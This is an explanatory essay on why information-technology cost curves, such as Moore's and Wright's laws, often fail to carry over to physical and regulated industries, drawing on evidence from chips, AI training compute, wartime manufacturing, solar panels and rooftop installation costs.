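# Why information-technology cost curves often fail to transfer to physical and regulated industries

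## What a cost curve is and how well it predicts

A cost curve shows how the cost of making something changes over time or as cumulative output grows. It usually tracks unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as a transistor, a watt of solar capacity or an approved drug. The best-known curve is for computer chips, which have become cheaper at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. People often expect other industries to follow the same pattern once they adopt digital tools. Solar panels did, though their costs fell more slowly. Nuclear power and drug development became more expensive for long periods, while construction costs hardly changed. These differences could come from the technologies, the institutions that build them or the rules they work under, and the cause matters for how far artificial intelligence can speed up the physical economy.

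Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, put the sceptical view at the Techonomy conference in August 2010. Exponential improvement is rare, he said, and "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, took the line from a CNET News report and then argued against it. Gates did allow exceptions. Ubergizmo's *Geeks Have Been Spoiled By Moore's Law* (2010) lists hard disks, fibre capacity and gene sequencing among them, with batteries as the slow case because of "deep physical limits". A report by the journalist Katie Fehrenbacher, excerpted in climateerinvest's *How Moore's Law Has Spoiled Us for The Energy Revolution* (2010), adds nuclear power, and there Gates gave a different explanation: projects took so long to get approved and built that few people wanted to invest. So even in one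 talk he blamed physics for one slow industry and procedure for another. (Batteries have since become far cheaper, so the physics was less binding than he thought.)

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later head of the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a regular interval. Forecasters have since stretched his name to cover a broader claim about cost. In this general form, Moore's law holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

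$$y_t = B e^{-mt}$$

Here $y_t$ is unit cost in year $t$, $B$ is the starting cost and $m$ sets how fast cost falls. Time is the only variable on the right-hand side, so the formula, taken literally, implies that cost keeps falling no matter how much anyone spends on research or builds.

Wright's law, or the experience curve, goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture by Theodore Wright. It holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

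$$y_t = B x_t^{-w}$$

Cumulative production, $x_t$, is the total number of units made up to year $t$. Doubling it multiplies cost by $2^{-w}$, so cost falls by a fraction $1 - 2^{-w}$, called the learning rate. An exponent of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20%, the figure Wright found for aircraft. If cost rises as production accumulates, the learning rate is negative.

Two industries with the same 20% learning rate can have very different annual cost declines if their cumulative production grows at different speeds. In a young, fast-growing industry, cumulative production might double every two years. After twenty years it has doubled ten times, and unit cost has fallen to $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of its starting level. In an old industry with a large stock of past output, cumulative production might double only every 15 years. After twenty years it has doubled one and a third times, and unit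 cost is still at 74% of its starting level. Ten doublings would take 150 years. Both industries cut unit cost by 20% with each doubling, but costs fall about 10.6% a year in the young one and 1.5% in the old one, so an observer who compared only the annual declines might well conclude that the old industry was bad at learning.

Real industries differ in both respects at once. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated cost trends, production growth and Wright exponents for 51 products. Here are six of them, with the logarithmic rates converted into ordinary percentages and doubling times:

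| Product | Fall in unit cost per year | Time for cumulative production to double | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 1.2 years | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 1.1 years | 38% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 2.2 years | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 1.9 years | 5% |
| Beer | 4% | 4.7 years | 15% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 7.5 years | 13% |

On a logarithmic scale, transistor costs fell about 23 times as fast as aluminium costs. Very roughly, transistor costs fell four times as much with each doubling of production, and production doubled six times as often. Wind turbines are unusual because their production grew about as fast as that of solar modules, but their costs barely changed. One possible explanation for the large differences in learning rates is design complexity, a measure of how many other parts must change when the hardest-to-improve part changes.

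### Testing the laws on past data

Nagy and colleagues tested which law forecasts better, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, from bulk chemicals to computer hardware to beer. Each record covered between 10 and 39 years. In a method called hindcasting, they chose a past year, fitted each law only to earlier data, forecast costs in later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every available pair of dates produced 37,745 forecast errors.

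The team compared six formulas: Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula in which cost depends only on annual output (pure economies of scale), and two hybrids. The hybrid that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it.

Wright's law predicted slightly better than the others. Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons. The economies-of-scale formula did worse at short ones, which suggests that accumulated production helps predict costs in a way that the current year's output does not. The difference was small, though, so scale probably accounts for a good part of the predictability. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

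A near tie looks strange when one law credits the calendar and the other credits production. The engineer Devendra Sahal had explained it in 1979. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially, so that $x_t = A e^{gt}$. Solve that for time, put the result into Moore's formula, and out comes

$$y_t = B \left(\frac{x_t}{A}\right)^{-m/g}$$

which is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. In the young industry above, $m$ is 0.112 and $g$ is 0.347, and their ratio is the 0.322 that goes with a 20% learning rate. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponents they measured directly sat close to $m/g$. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues later showed why the match is so good. A running total smooths out the booms and slumps in annual output, so cumulative production looks even more like a steady exponential than production does.

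The two laws make different predictions when production departs from its trend. If solar manufacturing suddenly expanded faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in costs, while Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling at the same rate. People who argue over subsidies care a lot about which law is right. One writer for the Council on Foreign Relations flatly rejected the idea that solar panels and batteries follow a Moore-like decline in cost. The 62 records could not settle the question because they contained too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

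Nagy and colleagues concluded that the cost curves of information technologies don't have a special form, since beer and offshore gas pipelines also improve exponentially, only more slowly. This fairly corrects the idea that computing obeys one kind of law and everything else another, but most of Gates's practical point still holds. Unit cost falls by 99% in a little over nine years at the transistor's rate, but the same fall takes about two centuries at aluminium's rate, which is too slow to plan a business around.

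### How wide the errors are

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far anyone should trust such extrapolations. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost moves by a typical amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. If $K$ is the size of a typical yearly shock and the forecaster has $n$ past yearly changes to estimate the trend from, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is roughly

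$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{n}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from accumulated future shocks, and the $\tau^2/n$ term comes from error in estimating the trend, which compounds with every year of the forecast. For solar modules, $K$ is about 0.15. A ten-year forecast based on five past changes is typically off by a factor of about 2.3, and one based on forty by about 1.7. In the data, a shock tends to be followed by another in the same direction, which makes these errors somewhat larger. Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies whose costs fell fastest had the most volatile declines.

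These errors are large for an investor but small for someone asking whether a technology will become ten times cheaper. Expert forecasts have not clearly been more accurate. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews a test on six other energy technologies in which both experts and extrapolation models tended to make the opposite error, predicting slower cost reductions than occurred.

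### Which technologies get into the data

All these tests relied on whatever records happened to exist. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, which excludes any that never reached the market or soon left it. Data from the early years of successful technologies are often missing too. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that the learning curve holds only for technologies already on sale, and that costs may even rise before then.

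Farmer and Lafond narrowed the field further, starting with 66 technologies and removing 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. A few, such as Brazilian ethanol, were getting cheaper but too erratically to pass the test, while the cost of nuclear electricity had a strong upward trend. Removing them made sense for a study of how improving technologies improve. But because the remaining 53 were selected partly for their falling costs, they are not evidence that technologies in general get cheaper. Coal's inflation-adjusted price, for example, has varied within a factor of about three for 150 years with no trend, while the price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

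Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, who reused most of this dataset, warn that it has "a strong sample bias". They suspect the same of the early studies that made a 20% learning rate look universal. The method is therefore useful for forecasting in an industry whose costs have already been falling for ten or twenty years, since the trend will probably continue, with errors of known size. It is of little use for predicting whether an industry's flat costs are about to start falling.

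### Whether production causes the savings

Governments that subsidise a young technology often hope to push it down its experience curve, which works only if producing more of it lowers its cost. The correlation between cumulative production and cost cannot establish this alone, because lower costs also increase sales and therefore production. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as better materials from another industry. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* describes the bias that arises when a curve uses cumulative production as its only variable and so attributes savings from research to manufacturing.

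The economist William Nordhaus used a small model to show how serious this problem can be. Suppose a product's makers learn nothing from experience, and its cost falls 5% a year purely because of progress elsewhere. Suppose too that each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and that demand would have grown 10% a year anyway. Production then grows 15% a year, and a regression of cost on cumulative production finds an exponent of 5/15. This implies a learning rate of about 21%, roughly Wright's classic figure, even though the makers learned nothing. Adding a time trend to the regression doesn't solve the problem when production grows exponentially, because cumulative production then rises at a steady percentage rate over time, and the regression cannot separate the two effects.

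Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, got round this problem by studying American arms production during the Second World War, when demand depended more on military need than on price. The government's criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but by March 1942 the War Production Board had cut them to three, with speed of delivery first and price no longer included. Production also rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, rather than growing steadily over time. Ford began building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the next spring, yet the labour hours per vehicle kept falling throughout. Economies of scale alone cannot explain that, but a steady time trend could, so the researchers needed many products with different production histories.

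They assembled three datasets: monthly labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives; and price indices for contracts in ten overlapping branches of the War Department. For each, they estimated how much of the cost decline was associated with a product's own cumulative production and how much with time alone. Time accounted for 33% of the decline in labour hours, 60% of the decline in unit costs and 54% of the decline in contract prices. With the time trend included, the corresponding learning rates are about 14%, 4% and 7%. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), still concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

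This is probably the best available evidence that production causes savings, and it also suggests that a simple experience curve can overstate them substantially. The split is rough, though. The estimate for contract prices is statistically weak, and the effect of experience disappears from that dataset if each branch is allowed its own time trend. The team had no product-level figures for research spending. The "time" share is also hard to interpret in wartime. For labour hours it exceeds 20% a year, far too fast for ordinary background progress, and some of it presumably came from new machinery and research that wartime spending paid for. The factories were also mostly making fixed designs, whereas solar and chip makers change their designs as they go.

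The same surge in orders also affected prices differently depending on the product. Prices fell as output accumulated for most branches of the War Department, but they rose for the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods that American factories had been making in large quantities long before the war.

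## How computer chips became cheap

Transistors fell in cost faster than almost any other product on record, mainly because their makers could keep shrinking them. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a modern silicon chip can carry billions of them. A switch in a computer only has to be clearly on or clearly off, and a smaller one does this as well as a larger one over a huge range of sizes. Builders can't keep shrinking houses to cut costs, because a roof beam has to carry a roof and a bedroom has to fit a bed.

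### What shrinking did

Chips start as a wafer, a disc of silicon about 300 mm across in modern factories. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating, and chemical steps then turn the pattern into transistors and wires. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Because the machine projects many features at once, a dense pattern takes about as long to expose as a sparse one, and most of the expense belongs to the wafer, however many transistors it holds:

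$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{\text{cost of a processed wafer}}{\text{working transistors on it}}$$

If engineers shrink every length on a chip to 0.7 of its original size, each transistor takes up about half the area, so a wafer holds about twice as many. Even if the finer process makes each wafer 40% more expensive, the cost per transistor falls by about 30%.

Smaller transistors were also faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing its behaviour, a method now known as Dennard scaling. Dividing all its dimensions and its voltage by a factor $S$ leaves the electric field inside unchanged. The transistor holds less charge, so it switches $S$ times as fast, and each switch uses $1/S^3$ of the energy. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so power per transistor falls to $1/S^2$. The same area now holds $S^2$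 as many transistors, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With $S$ at about 1.4, one generation gave twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, or 2.8 times the computing from the same area of silicon. Even if the wafer cost 40% more, the cost of a computation halved.

Chipmakers followed the recipe only loosely. They held the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, which made chips run hotter. The technical notes *Dennard scaling* date the real breakdown to around 2006, with early trouble in a 2004 version of Intel's Pentium 4. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch, so voltages could not keep falling, and more and more current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. Clock speeds have risen little since. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which speeds up only software that can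 divide its work among them.

### Copying, testing and selling chips

A chip company pays for a design and its set of lithography masks once, then prints the same design millions of times. Automated equipment tests the finished chips electrically, usually in seconds or minutes. If engineers alter a step in the process, they can compare the share of working chips before and after to decide whether to keep the change. The results can take months because a leading-edge wafer spends that long in the factory, but they come from thousands of near-identical trials under controlled conditions.

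Selling the chips is simple too. The factory needs permits, but one set covers everything it makes. A processor works the same way in Lagos as in Lima, and it doesn't need a redesign or a local council's approval for each place it is used. Governments restrict exports of some advanced chips, but they don't inspect the site where each one will go.

### What the decline cost

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the usual doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper counted "effective" researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and defined research productivity as the percentage growth in density divided by that number. Density kept growing at about the same rate while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, so productivity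 fell to an eighteenth. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the annual decline in productivity as 6.8%, which compounds to a factor of 18 in a little over 40 years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the working paper, objects that steady exponential growth is an odd thing to treat as normal. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling will therefore add about 32 million times as many transistors to each square millimetre as a doubling did then. Measured by transistors added, the average researcher became nearly two million times more productive. This is a good reason not to conclude that chip engineers have run out of ideas. But customers who expect costs to halve on schedule depend on percentage growth, and each further percentage point did take more researchers.

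The equipment became more expensive as well. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Abachy, an equipment marketplace, puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at $20 billion to $30 billion. The newest lithography machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light and come only from the Dutch company ASML, cost $300 million to $400 million each, according to Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate*. Only a company with enormous sales can spread these costs over enough chips to keep each one cheap. Chipmakers had those sales because each fall in cost opened new markets, from office computers to phones, and revenue from those markets paid for the next factory.

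### Cost per transistor since 2012

People who say that computing keeps getting cheaper may mean the cost of a transistor, the cost of a computation or the amount of computation that an AI system needs to reach a given ability. The last two multiply together:

$$\text{computing cost of a capability} = \text{cost per computation} \times \text{computations needed}$$

Cost per transistor affects only the cost per computation, and it is no longer falling much. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, after a length, such as 28 nm or 3 nm, though the names stopped matching any physical dimension long ago. In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued that 28 nm would be the last node to make transistors cheaper. He had an interest in the claim, because his company develops stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors. The evidence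 was also thin, as manufacturers keep their wafer costs secret. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reported a talk in which Greg Yeric of the chip designer Arm traced all the graphs of rising costs to a single report of modelled costs.

Better support came in 2023, when Milind Shah of Google, a large buyer of chips, told an engineering conference that the usual 0.7-fold change in transistor cost had "stalled at 28 nm". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes his data as showing a slight rise since 2012. The data appear to be in current dollars. If they are, an unchanged price would still mean a real fall of 2% or 3% a year, because American consumer prices rose about 40% between 2012 and 2025. On these figures, transistors are getting cheaper at about the same rate as aluminium, down from 39% a year in the past.

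SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the best version of the 3 nm process fits 56% more transistors on a wafer that costs 35% more. That makes each transistor about 14% cheaper, which the firm rated the weakest gain for a major process in more than 50 years. Other versions of 3 nm did not reduce the cost per transistor.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began 2 nm production in late 2025, but estimates of its cost per transistor vary with the reported wafer price. TechSpot puts the gain in density at roughly 15%. An October 2025 article on Design & Reuse put a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and expected a 2 nm wafer to cost over 50% more. A 50% increase would raise the cost per transistor by about 30%. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relayed a much smaller increase, which would leave cost per transistor within about 4% of its previous level.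 Neither estimate would restore the earlier rate of decline. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, also found wafer costs rising faster than density. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, concluded that cost per transistor had been nearly flat for years and is now rising at 2 nm and at A16, the node after it.

Some of the latest price increases have little to do with the difficulty of shrinking transistors. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* that TSMC plans to charge 5% to 10% more for advanced nodes in 2027, plus a further 10% to 15% for high-performance computing customers who want more than they originally ordered. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers were already receiving notices of increases. When an unchanged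 process costs more each year, demand and market power are likely causes. SemiAnalysis expects AI chips to take most of the 3 nm supply that phones and laptops used to dominate. TrendForce also cites TSMC's dominance, along with its costs, which include more than $65 billion invested in Arizona.

### Cost per computation

A computation can get cheaper even when transistors don't, because designers can get more work out of each one. A general-purpose processor uses many of its transistors to control which instructions run next, while an AI chip uses far more of them to multiply numbers. Neural networks also work well with short, imprecise numbers, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit ones. Using less electricity also lowers the cost of a computation. TSMC expects its 2 nm process to use 25% to 30% less power than 3 nm, which helps explain why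 customers pay for new nodes even when transistors don't get cheaper.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measures some of these gains in its *Data Insights* series. The number of Google AI chips shipped through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped was about 20% more powerful. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work.

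These figures measure output, and buyers may not see the savings, because the price of renting computing power can rise while the cost of producing it falls. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd noted that the price of computing might be trending up, as one would expect if better algorithms raised the value of chips faster than factories could increase supply.

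### Computation needed for a given AI capability

The fastest of the three declines comes from software. AI developers keep finding training methods and network designs that reach the same ability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the rate by first putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training computation $F$ like this:

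$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $k$ is the benefit of extra computation and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. The team estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size, so the team could attribute differences in capability to computation. The average estimate of $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. After a year of that growth, a developer can divide $F$ by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, and still reach the same capability.

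At a sixfold annual reduction, the computation needed falls by 99% in about two and a half years. The cost of a transistor took a little over nine years to fall that much in its best era. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, because the three Llama families gave quite different values of $k$. The newest family alone implies a 20-fold annual reduction, and the team could not explain why.

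A single yearly rate may also be the wrong description. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique saves 10% of the computation in a small run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly describes the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an improvement whose advantage over the older design grows with scale. Some of the measured progress may therefore depend on having the money for large runs.

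Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability at Anthropic, the AI company where he is chief science officer. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) highlights a comparison from his data. Three successive Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan used them to show how much reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, can add.

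Total spending has still risen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers have used the savings to build more capable systems and serve more customers, much as chip makers reinvested theirs.

### Why software copies cheaply and physical goods do not

A program or a trained AI model is a file. Copying it means setting switches in a storage device that already exists, which takes seconds and uses up almost nothing. If the first copy costs $F$ to develop and each further copy costs $c$, the average cost of $n$ copies is

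$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

For software, $c$ is close to zero. A program that cost $500 million to develop costs $500 per user when spread over a million users, and $5 per user over 100 million. A chip with the same development cost might need another $200 of manufacturing for every unit. Its average cost falls from $700 to $205 over the same range, and it can't fall below $200 without a change in how the factory works.

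Most physical goods have a large $c$, made up of materials, energy, machine time, labour and transport. A better design reduces $c$ only for units not yet built, whereas a better algorithm can run on chips already in use. AI services still have physical costs. Anthropic can copy Claude's model files for almost nothing, but if twice as many people use Claude for the same work, the company needs roughly twice as much chip time and electricity.

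## Where solar power became cheap and where it did not

The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 400-fold since 1980, even though every panel takes new glass, aluminium and silicon and can't be copied like a file. This makes panels the strongest case of a physical product following a steep cost curve. Installed rooftop systems have also become much cheaper, but American households still pay two or three times as much as Australian ones for similar systems.

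### Panel prices since 1980

Manufacturers price panels, also called modules, by the watt of power they deliver in full sunshine. The table combines factory costs from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) with recent market prices from the solar industry's annual technology roadmap (ITRPV, 2026). All figures are in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Dollars per watt | Measure |
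|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 39.50 | Factory cost |
| 2001 | 5.50 | Factory cost |
| 2012 | 1.50 | Factory cost |
| End of 2024 | 0.08 | Market price |
| End of 2025 | 0.09 | Market price |

ITRPV calculates a learning rate of 26% for 1976 to 2025, meaning that the price of panels fell by an average of 26% each time total shipments doubled. Manufacturers had shipped 3.1 gigawatts of panels in total by the end of 2003 and 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025. At that rate, those ten doublings would cut the price by 95%.

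Starting the series in 2006 raises the learning rate to 40.8%, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. Market conditions in both the first and last years inflate that rate. A shortage of purified silicon was pushing prices up in 2006, and in 2025 factories shipped only 706 gigawatts of panels although they could have made about 1,460. Some of the recent fall in price therefore probably came from lower manufacturer profits.

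Prices rose by about a cent in 2025 after China intervened in the market. In mid-2026 they were still slightly higher than at the start of the year, according to TaiyangNews' *PV Price Index* (2026). Shipments also barely grew, from 703 gigawatts in 2024 to 706 in 2025. At that pace, the next doubling of cumulative production will take four and a half years, about twice the average since 2003. Even if the learning rate stays at 26%, the price will then fall by about 6.5% a year instead of 13%.

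### What made panels cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the factories, which an experience curve can't show. They built up the cost of a panel from its parts:

$$\text{cost per watt} = \frac{\text{silicon} + \text{other materials} + \text{factory costs}}{\text{watts per panel} \times \text{share of output without faults}}$$

Factory costs here are labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. The team assumed that each tenfold increase in plant size cuts these costs by about 46% per panel. They then entered data for 1980, 2001 and 2012.

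Dividing the savings among the causes takes some care, because each improvement changes the value of the others. A more efficient panel saves less silicon per watt if the silicon is already thin and cheap. The team's solution was to multiply the logarithm of each change by a representative cost for the period. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, efficiency (the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity) rose from 8% to 13%. The representative cost was about $12.30 a watt in 2015 dollars, so efficiency saved

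$$12.30 \times \ln\frac{13}{8} \approx 6$$

dollars a watt, out of a total fall of $25. Here are the results for the whole period:

| What changed | 1980 | 2012 | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel efficiency | 8% | 15.2% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials per unit of area (1980 = 100) | 100 | 15 | 21% |
| Price of purified silicon per kilogram | $126 | $26 | 16% |
| Silicon used per unit of wafer area (1980 = 100) | 100 | 16 | 14% |
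| Area of each wafer | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% |
| Yearly output of a typical plant | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 11% |
| Share of output without faults | 75% | 95% | 7% |

A rise in other factory costs offset about 4%. No single change dominated, and the decline may have been so steady because other sources of savings were still available when one ran low. After 2001 the growth of factories became the largest cause, accounting for 36% of the savings, while the share from efficiency halved to 12%.

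The team also sorted the changes by the kind of effort behind them. Research and development accounted for 59% of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22%, and learning by doing, meaning small improvements from routine production, for only 7%. Practice on the factory floor therefore explains little of what the industry calls its learning rate. More sales made panels cheaper mainly by paying for research and larger plants.

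Many of those sales depended on governments, which guaranteed high prices for solar electricity or required utilities to buy it. Kavlak and colleagues estimated that such policies caused roughly 60% of the cost reduction. They added the effects of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that companies did that half in response to demand. Even if private research had contributed nothing, the estimate would be about a third.

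In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), Martin Green, a pioneer of silicon solar cells, objected that this accounting leaves out luck. He argued that panels would probably still be expensive without a series of chance encounters between people and events. The accounting can't rule that out, because it shows how much a larger factory saved but not whether anyone would have built the factory if a few careers had gone differently. A government that used the same subsidies for another product could not count on the same result.

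Solar manufacturers also had help from the chip industry. Until the mid-2000s they made most of their cells from silicon that chipmakers had rejected, and they borrowed methods for growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that other industries contributed at most 23% of the fall in solar's cost.

Batteries, which Gates described in 2010 as the slow case, are another factory-made product whose cost has since fallen sharply. Dardour and Zamora (2026) put the installed cost of a grid battery that can run for four hours at about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. That was nearly 30% less than a year earlier and 95% less than in 2010, an average fall of 18% a year.

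### Why installation improved more slowly

A rooftop solar panel needs an inverter to convert its current for household use, as well as a mounting frame, wiring, a design, a permit and an installation crew. Hirpara, in *Solar Installation Cost Breakdown*, quotes American benchmarks from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of panels for a home system fell from $3.28 to $0.40 a watt, and the cost of the whole system fell from $9.23 to $3.25. Panel costs fell by 88%, while all other costs combined fell by about half. By 2024, panels made up only 12% of the total cost.

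Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, extended the panel model to complete systems. They separated the features of equipment, such as efficiency and weight, from what they call soft technology: the time that each task takes, the wages, and the procedures for design and permits. Soft costs can depend on both. The labour for mounting panels, for instance, is

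$$\frac{\text{system size}}{\text{watts per panel}} \times \text{hours per panel} \times \text{hourly wage}$$

An 8-kilowatt system needs 40 panels of 200 watts or 20 panels of 400 watts. A crew working at the same pace installs the 20 panels in half the time.

Solar systems now cost about 1% of what they did in 1980, and improvements in soft technology caused only 10% to 15% of that fall, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*. This share alone proves little, because equipment was so expensive in 1980 that it was bound to account for most of the savings. But better hardware also caused nearly 80% of the fall in deployment costs themselves, Klemun explained in *Why soft technology matters for the clean energy transition* (2023), an article from her university, HKUST. Panel efficiency roughly doubled between 1980 and 2017, which cut the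 cost of a system by 17%, and 40% of that saving came through lower soft costs.

Installers adopted digital tools such as design software, which replaced hand-drawn plans, but Klemun found that such changes affected costs much less than better equipment did. Faster drafting saves only drafting time, whereas more efficient panels reduce the number of panels needed, the wiring and the mounting time.

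The split depends on how the researchers defined hardware. *Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment Dynamics* (Trancik, 2020), an early account of the model, explains that the model treats a panel as finished hardware once it leaves the factory. Better work inside the factory therefore counts as a hardware gain. Manufacturers greatly improved their procedures in plants where they controlled the conditions and repeated the same steps millions of times, so the results don't show that human procedures resist improvement in general.

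Hardware improvements also spread more easily. A manufacturer can ship a better panel anywhere, and the buyer gets the improvement without learning how it works. Knowledge of how to run a permit office or organise an installation crew stays with the people who have it. No major market went from relatively high soft costs to relatively low ones in the data from 1980 to 2017. German soft costs are about half of American ones.

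Klemun warns against treating all of these costs as waste. Some cover safety checks or a design that suits the customer, and one way to cut them would be to pay installers less.

### American and Australian rooftops compared

Estimates of the American price vary. The median quote on EnergySage, a website where installers compete for customers, was $2.49 a watt in the second half of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Expiring US tax credit drives record solar demand in H2 2025* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage 2025 Data Update* (2025) gives higher medians for systems installed in 2024, at $3.50 for cash buyers and $4.70 for borrowers. Lenders' fees, which installers add to the price, explain part of the difference between cash and loan prices.

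According to pv magazine's *Cutting solar permit delays could add 20 million US rooftop systems* (2025), Permit Power, a group that campaigns for simpler permits, claims that a 7-kilowatt system costs seven times as much in the United States ($28,000) as in Australia ($4,000). The group puts the German price at $10,000, or about $1.40 a watt. The Australian figure looks too low for a fair comparison and is probably the price after government subsidies. HeatSpring's *America sucks at selling solar* puts an 8.3-kilowatt Australian system at about $10,000 before incentives, or $1.20 a watt. On that basis, Americans who use EnergySage pay about twice as much as Australians, and typical American cash buyers pay nearly three times as much. Powers, Sekera and Woolfolk (2025), in *Local Solar*, also found a threefold gap.

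The price gap with Australia is therefore about $1.30 a watt based on EnergySage quotes and $2.30 for the typical cash buyer. Several costs contribute to it.

**Sales.** American installers spent about $0.60 a watt on finding customers in 2025, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie. HeatSpring blames low success rates, since each customer who signs also pays for the visits to those who didn't. Wood Mackenzie expects the cost to reach $0.84 in 2026, because a 30% federal tax credit for home buyers expired at the end of 2025 and installers are competing for fewer customers. (Losing the credit raised a buyer's net cost by 43% even where the installer's price stayed the same.)

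**Permits.** The solar entrepreneur Andrew Birch told pv magazine that permits and related barriers add $3,800 to $4,500 to the price of a system in New Jersey. For a 7.2-kilowatt system, the median size for American homes, that is $0.53 to $0.63 a watt. Birch chose New Jersey to argue for automated permits, so its costs may well be higher than average. But delays also lead some customers to cancel, and the installer must then spend more on finding others, so permits account for part of the sales cost too.

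Panels in the American benchmark for 2024 cost $0.40 a watt, about $0.30 more than the world market price. Tariffs on panels add at most roughly that much, because the difference also includes shipping and dealers' margins, which Australians pay as well. Tariffs on inverters and frames add further costs.

German and Australian crews install solar systems faster, according to research that Trancik cites, though it is unclear whether they became faster or always were.

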